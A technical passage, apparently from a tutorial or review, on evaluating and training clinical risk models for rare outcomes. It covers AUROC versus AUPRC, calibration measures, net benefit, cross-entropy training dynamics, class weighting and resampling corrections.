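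The numbers are right, and they show that a model with an AUROC of 0.91 can still produce many false alerts. That does not make AUROC misleading, because it was never a measure of false alerts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) and *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) both defend AUROC on similar grounds. Some of the criticism is wrong. For example, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) claims that AUROC approaches 1 as events become rarer. Rarity alone does not have this effect, because AUROC is calculated from recall, which uses only cases with the event, and the false positive rate, which uses only cases without it.

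McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make the most detailed case against the advice. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive, $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the share of negatives who score above $t$, $F(t)$ the share of all patients who do, and $\pi$ the event rate. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\right]\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

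AUROC and AUPRC both use the proportion of patients without the outcome who score higher than a patient with it, averaged over all patients with the outcome. Before averaging, AUPRC divides each proportion by the proportion of all patients who score higher, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for much more.

Suppose the hospital's model ranks a negative just above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 1/(100 × 9,900), or about one millionth, wherever they are in the ranking. The swap raises AUPRC by 0.005 if the pair is at the very top, but by only 0.0000006, about 8,000 times less, if the pair is at ranks 1,000 and 1,001 and 60 other positives rank above it.

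Swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it usually raises AUPRC more when the pair is higher in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, which is slightly too strong. If the $k$-th positive moves from rank $i+1$ to rank $i$, AUPRC (computed as average precision) rises by $k/(i(i+1))$ divided by the number of positives. In a ranking of ten negatives, then eleven positives, a negative and a positive, swapping the last two raises AUPRC more than swapping the tenth negative with the first positive, though such rankings are unusual.

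The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which errors matter, rather than on the event rate. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for screening, where the worst error is giving a low score to a patient who has the disease. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

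Their concern about fairness comes from another theorem. If one group of patients has a very low event rate and calibrated risks, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. They simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC made it worse in the group with the lower event rate. On four real datasets, the effect was mild. Results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates, but AUPRC favored the higher-rate group more as the gap in rates grew.

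McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

AUPRC can still be useful when a hospital can respond to only ten alerts a day, because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which matters most to that hospital. But precision at the recall the hospital wants is a more direct measure and is easier to interpret.

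In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) tested whether AUPRC is also better than AUROC at detecting small differences between models. Beam simulated 10,000 patients with normally distributed scores, in one setting with exactly 100 positives, and converted the uncertainty in AUPRC to the AUROC scale to compare the two measures. For models with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.85, AUPRC was less precise, typically by about 10% and by about 30% for the weakest model at a 1% event rate. It was more precise only for models with an AUROC of 0.95, at event rates of 20% or less. For a model predicting readmission from 69,973 records of diabetes patients, the 95% interval was 0.014 wide with AUROC and 0.025 with AUPRC.

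These results depend on the assumption that a better model raises the scores of all positives by the same amount. If a training loss mainly improves the top of the ranking, the improvement could be clearer in AUPRC than in AUROC. Reporting both is reasonable when comparing losses on a single test set, because the event rate is the same for every model.

### Whether the predicted risks are right

Neither area depends on the size of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave both areas unchanged. Calibration therefore needs its own measures, and many studies omit them. In the literature review by Mosquera and colleagues, only 9 of 54 chest x-ray studies with imbalanced test sets considered calibration.

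The simplest check compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks. If the risks at our hospital add up to 200 and 100 patients have the event, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5. The calibration intercept $a$ expresses the same kind of error on the logit scale, and the calibration slope $b$ measures the spread of the risks. They come from two separate regressions of the outcome on the logit of the predicted risk $p$:

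$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1)=a+\text{logit}(p)\qquad\qquad \text{logit}\,P(y=1)=a'+b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

If a model gives everyone a risk of 2% and the event rate is 1%, the calibration intercept is −0.70, so the predicted odds are about twice what they should be. A calibration slope of 0.5 means that the predicted differences between patients are too large. If one patient's predicted odds are nine times another's, the actual ratio is only three.

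Van Calster and colleagues illustrate these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91, a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81. It ranked the women well, and its estimates had about the right spread but were too low overall.

A reliability curve (or calibration plot) shows the observed frequency of the event at each level of predicted risk, and lies on the diagonal if the predictions are right. It can reveal predicted risks that are too high in one range and too low in another, which the calibration intercept and slope may miss. At a 1% event rate, nearly all patients are in the bottom left corner of the plot, so the rest of the curve depends on few patients and needs confidence intervals.

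The expected calibration error reduces this curve to one number. It divides patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gaps between the mean predicted risk $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$, weighted by the number of patients $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\right|$$

When the outcome is rare, a low ECE is weak evidence that a model is useful. At a 1% event rate, a model that predicts zero for everyone has an ECE of only 0.01, because all patients fall in one bin where the predicted and observed rates differ by that amount. A model that predicts 1% for everyone has an ECE of 0.

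A model with serious errors can also score well. Suppose our hospital's model predicts a 60% risk for 50 patients, but only 10 of them (20%) have the event, and its predictions for the other 9,950 are right. The gap for the 50 patients is 0.40, but they make up only 0.5% of patients, so the ECE is 0.002. That is lower than the ECE of the model that predicts zero, even though these 50 are the patients doctors would treat differently because of their predicted risk.

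Bins of equal size also hide the error. With ten bins, the 50 patients share the top one with 950 others. If those others have a risk of 4%, the bin's predicted risk is 6.8% and its observed frequency is 4.8%, which looks like a modest error. Ebrahim avoided bins by averaging the gap along a smooth curve, but this average still gives the 50 patients little weight.

### The Brier score and proper measures

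Like cross-entropy, the Brier score (the mean of $(p-y)^2$) is strictly proper, so only the correct risks get the best expected score. But its value depends strongly on the event rate. At a 1% event rate, predicting zero for everyone scores 0.01, and predicting 1% for everyone scores 0.0099. (Van Calster and colleagues mistakenly print 0.09 for the latter.) At that rate, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores would have a Brier score of about 0.0096.

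The Brier scores of a useful model and no model therefore differ very little. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score can favor naive systems as a result. A naive system can score better than a model that ranks patients well but is somewhat miscalibrated, though it can outscore a model with correct risks only by chance. The scaled Brier score makes the difference easier to see. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the score from predicting the event rate for everyone, and it is about 0.03 for the calibrated model above. With cross-entropy, by contrast, the model that predicts zero has infinite loss as soon as one patient has the event.

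F1 and accuracy are not proper at most thresholds, so they can rank a worse model above a better one. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the predicted risks moved closer to the truth and all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. Of the 32 measures they assessed, only F1 was neither proper nor clearly a measure of either statistical performance or the value of decisions.

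### Calibration error among positives and negatives

Ordinary measures give positives so little weight that some researchers assess calibration separately for positives and negatives. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh argued that models tend to underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good, and proposed computing a separate Brier score for each class. Mosquera and colleagues recommend adding the two scores to get a balanced Brier score.

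A correct risk prediction can count as a large error. If 100 patients each have a 10% risk of an event, a good model predicts 10% for all of them, and about ten have the event. Among those ten, the average gap between the predicted risk and the outcome is 90 percentage points.

The effect is extreme at a 1% event rate. A perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80 gives patients who have the event an average risk of only 3.7%, again assuming normal scores. Its balanced Brier score is 0.93. A model that assigns every patient a 50% risk scores 0.25 on patients with the event and 0.25 on those without, or 0.50 in total, so it seems much better. The balanced score is lowest for the risks that would be correct if half of all patients had the event.

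Lechuga López and colleagues base their main conclusion on a calibration error of this kind. For gastrointestinal hemorrhage, which 7.1% of training patients had, their LSTM had an overall ECE of 0.6 percentage points, but the ECE was 91.6 points for patients with the condition and 6.9 for those without it. The pattern recurs across the conditions, and they interpret it as severe miscalibration that the overall ECE does not reflect.

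They give two definitions, however: the first groups patients by the model's predicted class, while the formula groups them by the true label. Under the formula, every patient in the positive group has the event, so the observed frequency is always 100%. A model that predicted a 7.1% risk for every patient would have errors of 92.9 percentage points for positives and 7.1 for negatives, almost exactly the reported figures. The LSTM's AUROC for this condition was 0.63, so these errors are what one would expect from a model that predicts reasonable risks but separates patients poorly.

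Putting more weight on the positives in the loss of a second model, which also used chest x-rays, reduced the error among positives but raised the average ECE from 2.1 to 4.9 points. The same reading explains this result, because higher predicted risks for everyone would have both effects.

Checking calibration makes sense in groups that a doctor could identify before the outcome is known, such as patients with a predicted risk above 20% or patients over 80 years old. The average predicted risk should equal the share of patients who have the event in such a group, but not in a group chosen because its patients had the event.

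### Scoring over a range of event rates

Good ranking and calibration do not by themselves show that a model leads to better decisions. Net benefit addresses this directly by subtracting the harm of false alerts from the benefit of true ones:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $t$ is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile, and choosing it is a separate clinical question. A hospital that accepts up to nine false alerts for each true one has a $t$ of 10%, so each false alert cancels a ninth of the benefit of a true one. The 80 true and 495 false alerts in the first example have a net benefit of 0.0025, equivalent to finding 25 positives per 10,000 admissions with no false alerts. If the hospital accepted only four false alerts per true one, the same alerts would have a net benefit of −0.0044, which is worse than having no alerts.

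Net benefit also depends on the event rate, which may differ at the next hospital or change over time. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose averaging it over a plausible range. The user first sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error, and then a lower and an upper limit for the event rate. For each rate in between, the method multiplies the odds of every predicted risk to match the new event rate, reweights the positives and negatives in the test set, and calculates the net benefit. (Their version credits true negatives instead of subtracting false positives.)

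The average is uniform over the log-odds of the event rate. For a range of 0.5% to 2%, about half the weight falls below 1%. Flores and colleagues show that this average equals a form of cross-entropy with the predicted risks clipped to a limited range, so it needs only one calculation per patient. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to averaging over all possible event rates, most of which do not occur in any hospital.

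Unlike AUROC, this score gets worse when the predicted risks are wrong within the range that matters. Flores and colleagues applied the approach to predictions of in-hospital death in the public part of eICU. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. African American patients made up only about 10% of the data, and about 10% of patients died, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about eICU.

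Like the precision rule, the method assumes that positives and negatives each look the same at every event rate. It also requires defensible limits for the event rate. Flores and colleagues extend it to uncertain error costs, but they list the complexity of the resulting formulas as a limitation. For one hospital with a stable event rate, ordinary net benefit at a few values of $t$ is simpler and probably sufficient.

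### What to report

For any clinical model, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a smoothed reliability curve, net benefit, and a plot that shows predicted risks separately for positives and negatives. For rare outcomes, the calibration intercept and slope are worth adding, as are precision and recall at the intended threshold. Reports should also include the event rate, the number of positives and, wherever possible, confidence intervals for the performance estimates. AUPRC, the Brier score and cross-entropy are useful extras for comparing models on the same patients.

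| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the model ranks patients overall | The number of false alerts, and whether the risks are right |
| Precision and recall at the intended threshold | The share of alerts that are right and the share of positives found | Performance at other thresholds, and precision at other event rates |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Whether risks are too high on average, or too extreme | Errors limited to one range of risk |
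| Smoothed reliability curve | Where the risks are too high or too low | How well the model separates patients; the upper end is uncertain with few positives |
| Predicted risks of positives and negatives | How much the two groups overlap, and how many patients get a high risk | Whether those risks are right |
| Net benefit | Whether the alerts do more good than harm at a given error cost | Whether poor ranking or poor calibration is to blame, and the value at other event rates |

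## Training with ordinary cross-entropy on few positives

Many researchers replace cross-entropy when positives are rare because they believe it trains a model to ignore them. We can check this by following one network as it trains on 70 positives and 6,930 negatives from the hospital with 10,000 admissions.

### The first steps

Each step of training changes the weights according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as a weight increases. Every patient affects the weights through the logit $z$, and with cross-entropy the gradient on the logit is the predicted risk minus the label:

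$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z}=p-y$$

At a predicted risk of 50%, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.5 for a negative, so training lowers the logit, and −0.5 for a positive, so training raises it.

A new network predicts a risk of about 50% for everyone, because its weights are small random numbers and its output bias (the constant in the logit) is zero. The gradients of the 6,930 negatives add up to 3,465 and those of the 70 positives to −35, so the first steps mainly lower the bias, and with it everyone's risk. As the risks fall, the gradient of each negative shrinks and that of each positive grows. When everyone's risk is 1%, the negatives contribute 6,930 × 0.01 = 69.3 and the positives 70 × (−0.99) = −69.3, which cancel. The bias settles near ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, the log-odds of the event rate, though it can drift later because the hidden state also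 affects the average logit. When it first settles, the gradient of a positive is 99 times that of a negative, without any class weighting.

So far the network has learned only the event rate, yet its average loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.056. Learning to rank patients with an AUROC of 0.80 would lower the loss by only another 0.007, assuming the predicted risks are correct and the scores are normally distributed. It is therefore normal for a training curve to drop sharply and then look flat, and the network learns to rank patients during the flat part.

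Starting the bias at −4.6 avoids an early stretch of training spent mostly on learning that the outcome is rare. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which proposes a different loss for finding objects in images, recommends starting with a predicted probability of about 0.01 for the rare class, and reports steadier training with cross-entropy too. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a typical rate of 0.001, moving the bias alone from 0 to −4.6 would take about 4,600 steps, or 42 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 64 patients. In practice it takes fewer steps, because the other weights also lower the logits.

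Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this early phase the minority initial drop. With 60 examples of the common class for each one of the rare class, recall for the common class reached 1 within the first epoch while recall for the rare class was zero. They show that a small step is certain to lower the loss on the rare class only if

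$$1+C\cos\alpha>0$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients of the two classes and $C$ is the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's. Early in training, $C$ is proportional to the imbalance. If it is 99, the loss on positives rises as soon as the angle exceeds 90.6 degrees.

Some of this drop in recall is harmless, since a network that correctly gives every patient a 1% risk has zero recall at a threshold of 50%. Initializing the output bias to the log-odds of the outcome should remove much of the rest, because the total gradients from the two classes then start at about the same size.

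A model can still take a long time to learn the features that distinguish a small group. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, trained an image network on the majority group alone and then continued on all the data, of which the minority made up 3%. The network needed another 469 epochs on average to settle, although its weights changed by only 0.6% overall. Training first on the majority alone exaggerates the delay, but the result shows how a model can appear to have finished training before it has.

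### Batches without a positive

With a 1% event rate, the probability that a batch of 64 patients has no positives is 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%. In an epoch of about 110 batches, roughly 58 have no positives, 37 have one and 15 have two or more.

Batches without positives do not bias the training, but the gradients are noisy. When everyone's risk is 1%, the gradients on the logits in a batch of 64 add up to 0.64 with no positive, −0.36 with one and −1.36 with two, and they average zero over all batches. In a batch with one positive, that patient's gradient is larger than those of the 63 negatives combined, so the step depends heavily on that patient's peculiarities. Francazi and colleagues found that giving the two classes gradients of equal length prevents the initial drop when every step uses the whole dataset, but not when batches are small, because the direction of the rare class's gradient is too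 noisy.

Larger batches make the gradient less noisy. With 512 patients per batch, the average batch has five positives and only 0.6% of batches have none. Adam also smooths the noise by averaging gradients over roughly the last ten batches, which together have about six positives when the batch size is 64.

### Does cross-entropy favor the majority?

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, which can favor a very different model than minimizing the overall classification error would. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* (Morales, Bru-Cordero and Martínez-López, 2026) makes the common claim that maximum likelihood "biases the model toward the majority class", but incorrectly explains this by saying that maximum likelihood minimizes the overall classification error.

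The gradient shows why the claim is wrong on average. At the optimum, the gradient on the output bias is zero, so

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)=0$$

The predicted risks in the training set add up to the number of positives, so the mean predicted risk equals the event rate. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) derive this for logistic regression in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*. In logistic regression, the same equation holds for each predictor, so if a predictor marks patients with diabetes, the mean predicted risk among those patients also equals their event rate. The final layer of a network is a logistic regression on the hidden state, so the equality of mean predicted risk and event rate, which comes from the bias term, holds for any architecture.

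The average predicted risk matches the observed rate in the training data only if the model's output bias is free to reach its optimum, and two common practices prevent this. One is applying weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the output bias as well. If the penalty is 0.0005 times the squared bias, a model without predictors gives a mean risk of 1.4% instead of 1%. The other is stopping training early. Weight decay on the output bias makes a rare event look too common, as does stopping before the bias has come down from zero. This is the opposite of the supposed tendency to favor the majority class. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), a paper on insurance, treats the error from early stopping as well known and removes it by rescaling the predictions until their average matches the observed average in the training data. For risks, shifting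 the logits is safer because rescaling could produce values above 100%.

The low recall usually cited as evidence for the claim comes from the threshold. At a 1% event rate and a threshold of 50%, a model with perfectly correct risks, an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores would flag about one positive in 1,800. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would still flag only 21% of positives. Lowering the threshold to 1% raises the first model's recall to 72% without changing its risks, though the model then also flags 28% of negatives. Morales and colleagues themselves note that moving the threshold can achieve gains similar to resampling without harming calibration.

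### The small-sample bias that does exist

Maximum likelihood estimates of the coefficients are biased in small samples. For a model with only an intercept, fitted to 10,000 patients with 100 positives, the estimated intercept is too low by about 0.005 on average. This is about one-twentieth of its standard error, 0.10. The bias grows with fewer positives and more predictors. If a combination of predictors separates the positives from the negatives perfectly, the estimates become infinite.

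Firth's correction adds a penalty to the likelihood that removes most of this bias and keeps the coefficients finite. It can also raise the average predicted risk above the observed event rate, as Puhr and colleagues show with a small example. Five of 100 patients without a risk factor have the event, as does one of five patients with the risk factor. Maximum likelihood gives risks of 5% and 20%, which average 5.71% across all 105 patients, matching the observed rate. Here Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a patient to each of the four cells of the table, and these extra patients have an event rate of 50%. The risks become 5.4% and 25%, and the average across the original patients rises to 6.38%.

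In a regression with 15 predictors, Firth's correction would raise the mean risk at our hospital from 1% to about 1.08%, by Puhr and colleagues' rough formula. FLIC, the reference method in Ebrahim's simulation, avoids this by re-estimating the intercept and keeping Firth's other coefficients, which gives 4.9% and 22.8% in the example. King and Zeng's well-known method for rare events instead adds a further amount to each risk, which doubles the error in the mean. King and Zeng accept this because they claim the method makes the typical error for individual patients smaller.

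None of this transfers easily to a large network. Firth's penalty uses the determinant of a matrix with one row for each weight, and that determinant is zero when a regression has more coefficients than patients. Large networks therefore need other ways to keep their weights from growing.

### Memorizing 70 patients

A network with thousands of weights can learn to recognize 70 individual positive sequences. Hourly labels make this easier, since one death can supply 24 nearly identical positives. Once every positive in the training set scores above every negative, the network can lower its loss by scaling up its logits. A positive with a predicted risk of 90% still has a gradient of −0.1, so the logits keep growing and the risks approach 0% and 100%. The mean predicted risk in the training data still equals the event rate, because 70 patients have a risk near 100% and the rest near zero,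 but the risks predicted for new patients are far too extreme.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for logistic regression with at least as many coefficients as patients. If training continues indefinitely, the coefficients and the expected loss on new patients both grow without limit, even when the true model is a logistic regression. If training stops at the right time, the predicted risks approach the true risks as the sample grows. Stopping early works much like weight decay. For matching stopping times and weight decay strengths, the two methods give coefficient vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of at most 3.4 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

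Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) prove a similar result for shallow networks in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*. But the right stopping time in Wu and colleagues' theorem depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so a hospital has to estimate the stopping time from validation data.

### Choosing a checkpoint on 15 positives

The usual method is to save the network after each epoch and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Our hospital has 1,500 validation patients, 15 of them positive. If a checkpoint gives one of those 15 a risk of 0.01% instead of 1%, the average loss rises by 0.003, nearly half of the 0.007 difference between a useful model and one that predicts the event rate for every patient. Two equally good checkpoints whose logits for individual positives differ at random by about 0.5 would typically differ by 0.0013 in validation loss. The lowest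 validation loss among dozens of checkpoints is therefore partly due to luck, and is too optimistic as an estimate of the loss on new patients.

Ranking and calibration are often best at different epochs. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the validation loss into a part that could be removed by correcting the predicted risks and a part that measures how well the model separates the classes. In an example with an image network, the two parts reached their minimum at different epochs, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss was a compromise. The paper proposes choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by one fitted number, and then correcting the final model in the same way. This helped on most of the 65 tables with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller datasets were noisier. With imbalanced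 data the correction also needs an intercept, and fitting both the multiplier and the intercept on 15 positives after every epoch would add more noise. For this hospital, plain validation cross-entropy seems the safer choice.

Some evidence supports choosing model settings by cross-entropy rather than AUROC, though it comes from tree models rather than networks. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, used 15 measures to choose settings for models of dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer in Dutch general practice records. Each outcome had between 1,000 and 1,300 positives, at event rates of 0.6% to 3%. Choosing by AUROC often did not produce the highest AUROC on the test set. Choosing by cross-entropy gave good ranking and good calibration with gradient boosting. With AdaBoost,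 an older boosting method, the settings that ranked best had the worst calibration, and all the others lost at least 10% in AUROC. Individual predicted risks also varied widely with the choice of measure, and one patient's risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1.5% to 51% across the gradient boosting models.

### Networks that differ only in the seed

Even with the data, settings and selection rule fixed, a network's predictions depend on the random seed, which determines its starting weights and the order of its batches. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (2020), Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues trained 200 LSTMs on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, changing only the seed. The networks had similar AUROCs, with a mean of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003, but their predicted risks for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage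 points. With each network's threshold set to give 70% recall, some networks flagged patients that others did not. The database had thousands of deaths, so these differences can occur even with many positives.

Networks that differ only in their random seed may rank patients less consistently when there are fewer positives. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, trained ten feedforward networks with different seeds for each of four kinds of hospital admission, using Stanford records. For emergency admissions, with 104,123 positives, two networks put about 97% of patient pairs in the same order. For diabetes admissions, with 701 positives among five million predictions, the figure was only 79%, compared with 95% for logistic regressions. The number of positives doesn't fully explain the difference, since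 the figure for lung disease (COPD) admissions was 98% with only 1,228 positives.

Miller and Blume (2026) compare the effect of the seed with that of the data in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They retrained each of their models 100 times on simulated patients and on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died. The table gives the width of the range that held 95% of a patient's predicted risks, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% and models trained on 500 patients.

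| Model | New training data each time | Same data, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver | 26 points | 0 points |
| Logistic regression, trained in small random steps | 24 points | 8 points |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49 points | 14 points |

Here the effect of the seed is less than a third as large as that of new data, although Miller and Blume call the two comparable. The middle row shows that some of the instability comes from the training algorithm, since the same regression doesn't vary with the seed when fitted with an exact solver. In GUSTO-I, the networks' predictions also varied more than those of logistic regression, mostly for high-risk patients. Many of these patients had predicted risks well above the 7% threshold, so their predictions changed more often than the decision would have.

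### What to try before changing the loss

Several simple changes address these problems while keeping ordinary cross-entropy. The hospital can start the output bias at the log-odds of the event rate, use larger batches, and choose a small network with weight decay on every parameter except that bias. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also makes memorizing harder.

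Repeated splits make the choice of checkpoint depend less on luck. The hospital can keep its test set aside, run five-fold cross-validation on the other 8,500 patients, 85 of whom are positive, and pick the epoch with the lowest average validation loss. All 85 positives then contribute to the choice instead of 15, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.4. The same procedure can set the weight decay strength.

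Finally, the hospital can train perhaps ten networks with different seeds and average their predicted risks. The cross-entropy of the averaged risks can never be higher than the networks' average cross-entropy, and is lower whenever they disagree. Averaging Dusenberry and colleagues' 200 LSTMs gave a cross-entropy of 0.205, against 0.209 for a typical single network. If each network's mean risk equals the event rate, averaging risks rather than logits also preserves that equality. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that averages of ten networks agreed on 99% of patient pairs, more than logistic regression did, with no change in AUROC. They tested this only for emergency admissions, not for diabetes, where the networks disagreed most.

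Ten networks trained on the same 70 positives are all affected by whatever is unusual about those patients. Averaging their predictions removes most of the variation between seeds but very little of the variation between samples, which was the larger of the two in Miller and Blume's simulation.

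## What each alternative loss makes the network estimate

Replacing cross-entropy with another loss usually changes what the network's output means. With some losses, an output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%, while with others it corresponds to no particular risk. We can find out which by working out the output that would minimize the loss if the network had unlimited data and could fit any pattern. In this section, $p$ is the true risk of a group of patients with identical records, and $q$ is the risk the network predicts for them.

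### Proper losses

The average cross-entropy for such a group is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

If the true risk is $p$ and the network predicts $q$, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to $q$ is $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=p$. For a true risk of 1%, the expected loss is 0.0560 for a prediction of 1%, 0.0591 for 2% and 0.0579 for 0.5%. A loss is proper if predicting the true risk minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well.

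Some losses take a number on another scale, which the right function then converts to a risk. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) calls the combination of loss and function a proper composite loss. For example, the exponential loss for an output $z$ is $e^{-z}$ for a positive and $e^{z}$ for a negative. The output that minimizes it is half the logit of the true risk, so the risk is the sigmoid of $2z$. Applying the sigmoid to $z$ instead would turn a risk of 1% into 9.1%.

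The hinge loss of support vector machines is $\max(0,1-z)$ for a positive and $\max(0,1+z)$ for a negative. The best output $z$ is −1 for every true risk below 50%, so patients with risks of 1% and 40% get the same score, and no formula can recover their risks from it.

An improper loss can still be usable if each true risk has a different best output, because we can then calculate the risk from the output. But the calculation is exact only for the ideal network, and a network trained on 70 positives may be far from ideal.

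### Class weighting

Class weighting multiplies the loss on positives by a factor $w$:

$$-\left[\,w\,y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

The expected loss is then $-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and the prediction that minimizes it is

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{logit}\,q=\text{logit}\,p+\ln w$$

A common choice for $w$ is the number of negatives per positive, which is 6,930/70 = 99 in our hospital's training set. The shift is then ln 99, or 4.6. A true risk of 1% becomes 50%, and a true risk of 5% becomes 84%. To recover the true risk, one subtracts $\ln w$ from the logit, which is the same as calculating

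$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

Weighting also changes the best initial value for the output bias. With $w=99$, the positives' and negatives' contributions to the bias gradient cancel when every patient's predicted risk is 50%, so the bias should start at 0 instead of −4.6.

The shift is the same for every patient, so it leaves the ranking of patients for any one outcome unchanged, but it can reorder the outcomes for a single patient. Suppose a network gives a patient a 10% risk of pneumonia and a 1.5% risk of a rarer complication. With weights of 9 and 99, the outputs become 50% and 60%, and the rarer complication looks more likely. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (Goto, 2026) derives when such reversals happen.

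Goto also shows that a real model's logits may not shift by the full $\ln w$. Some boosted-tree models cap each tree's contribution to the logit at $c$ times the learning rate $\eta$. If boosting starts from the observed event rate, the average shift after $T$ trees cannot exceed $T\eta c$. With 60 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and $c = 1$, the limit is 3, but the correction subtracts 4.6, so the corrected odds would be about a fifth of what they should be, or less. Without a cap, a predicted risk can come so close to 1 that the software stores it as exactly 1, and the correction then leaves it at 1. Keeping the logits avoids this problem.

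In neural networks the shift can fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that loss weights strongly affect a network early in training, but that for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 the effect disappears after enough epochs. Once a network has memorized its positives, each of them has a loss near zero, and multiplying that loss by 99 still leaves it near zero. A penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters restores part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also finds that such a penalty restores part of the effect on an image task, but that dropout does not.

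If the shift has disappeared and the hospital still subtracts 4.6, a 1% risk becomes 0.01%. The hospital can check the correction by adding up the corrected risks of new patients, which should roughly equal the number of events among them.

### Resampling and moving the threshold

Resampling makes the same shift, and Bayes' rule shows why. For a patient with record $x$ and an event rate of $\pi$,

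$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{event})}{P(x\mid\text{no event})}$$

Dropping negatives at random changes only the first factor. If the hospital keeps a share $\beta$ of its negatives, everyone's odds are divided by $\beta$. Keeping 70 of the 6,930 negatives makes $\beta$ equal to 1/99, which has the same effect on the ideal output as a weight of 99. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the correction as

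$$p=\frac{\beta q}{\beta q+1-q}$$

On the logit scale, this adds $\ln\beta$, which is −4.6 here. Including each positive 99 times in the training data gives exactly the same total loss as a weight of 99. Making half of every batch positive has the same effect on the ideal output. If a hospital uses both balanced batches and a weight of 99, the logits shift twice, and the network outputs 99% for a true risk of 1%.

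*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the rule for converting a patient's risk from one event rate to another. The rule multiplies the patient's odds by the odds of the event at the new rate and divides by the odds at the old rate. It assumes that the distribution of patient characteristics among positives is the same at both rates, and that the same is true among negatives. If the hospital matched each positive to negatives of the same age, the training data would no longer show how age affects risk, and multiplying every patient's odds by the same number could not restore that information.

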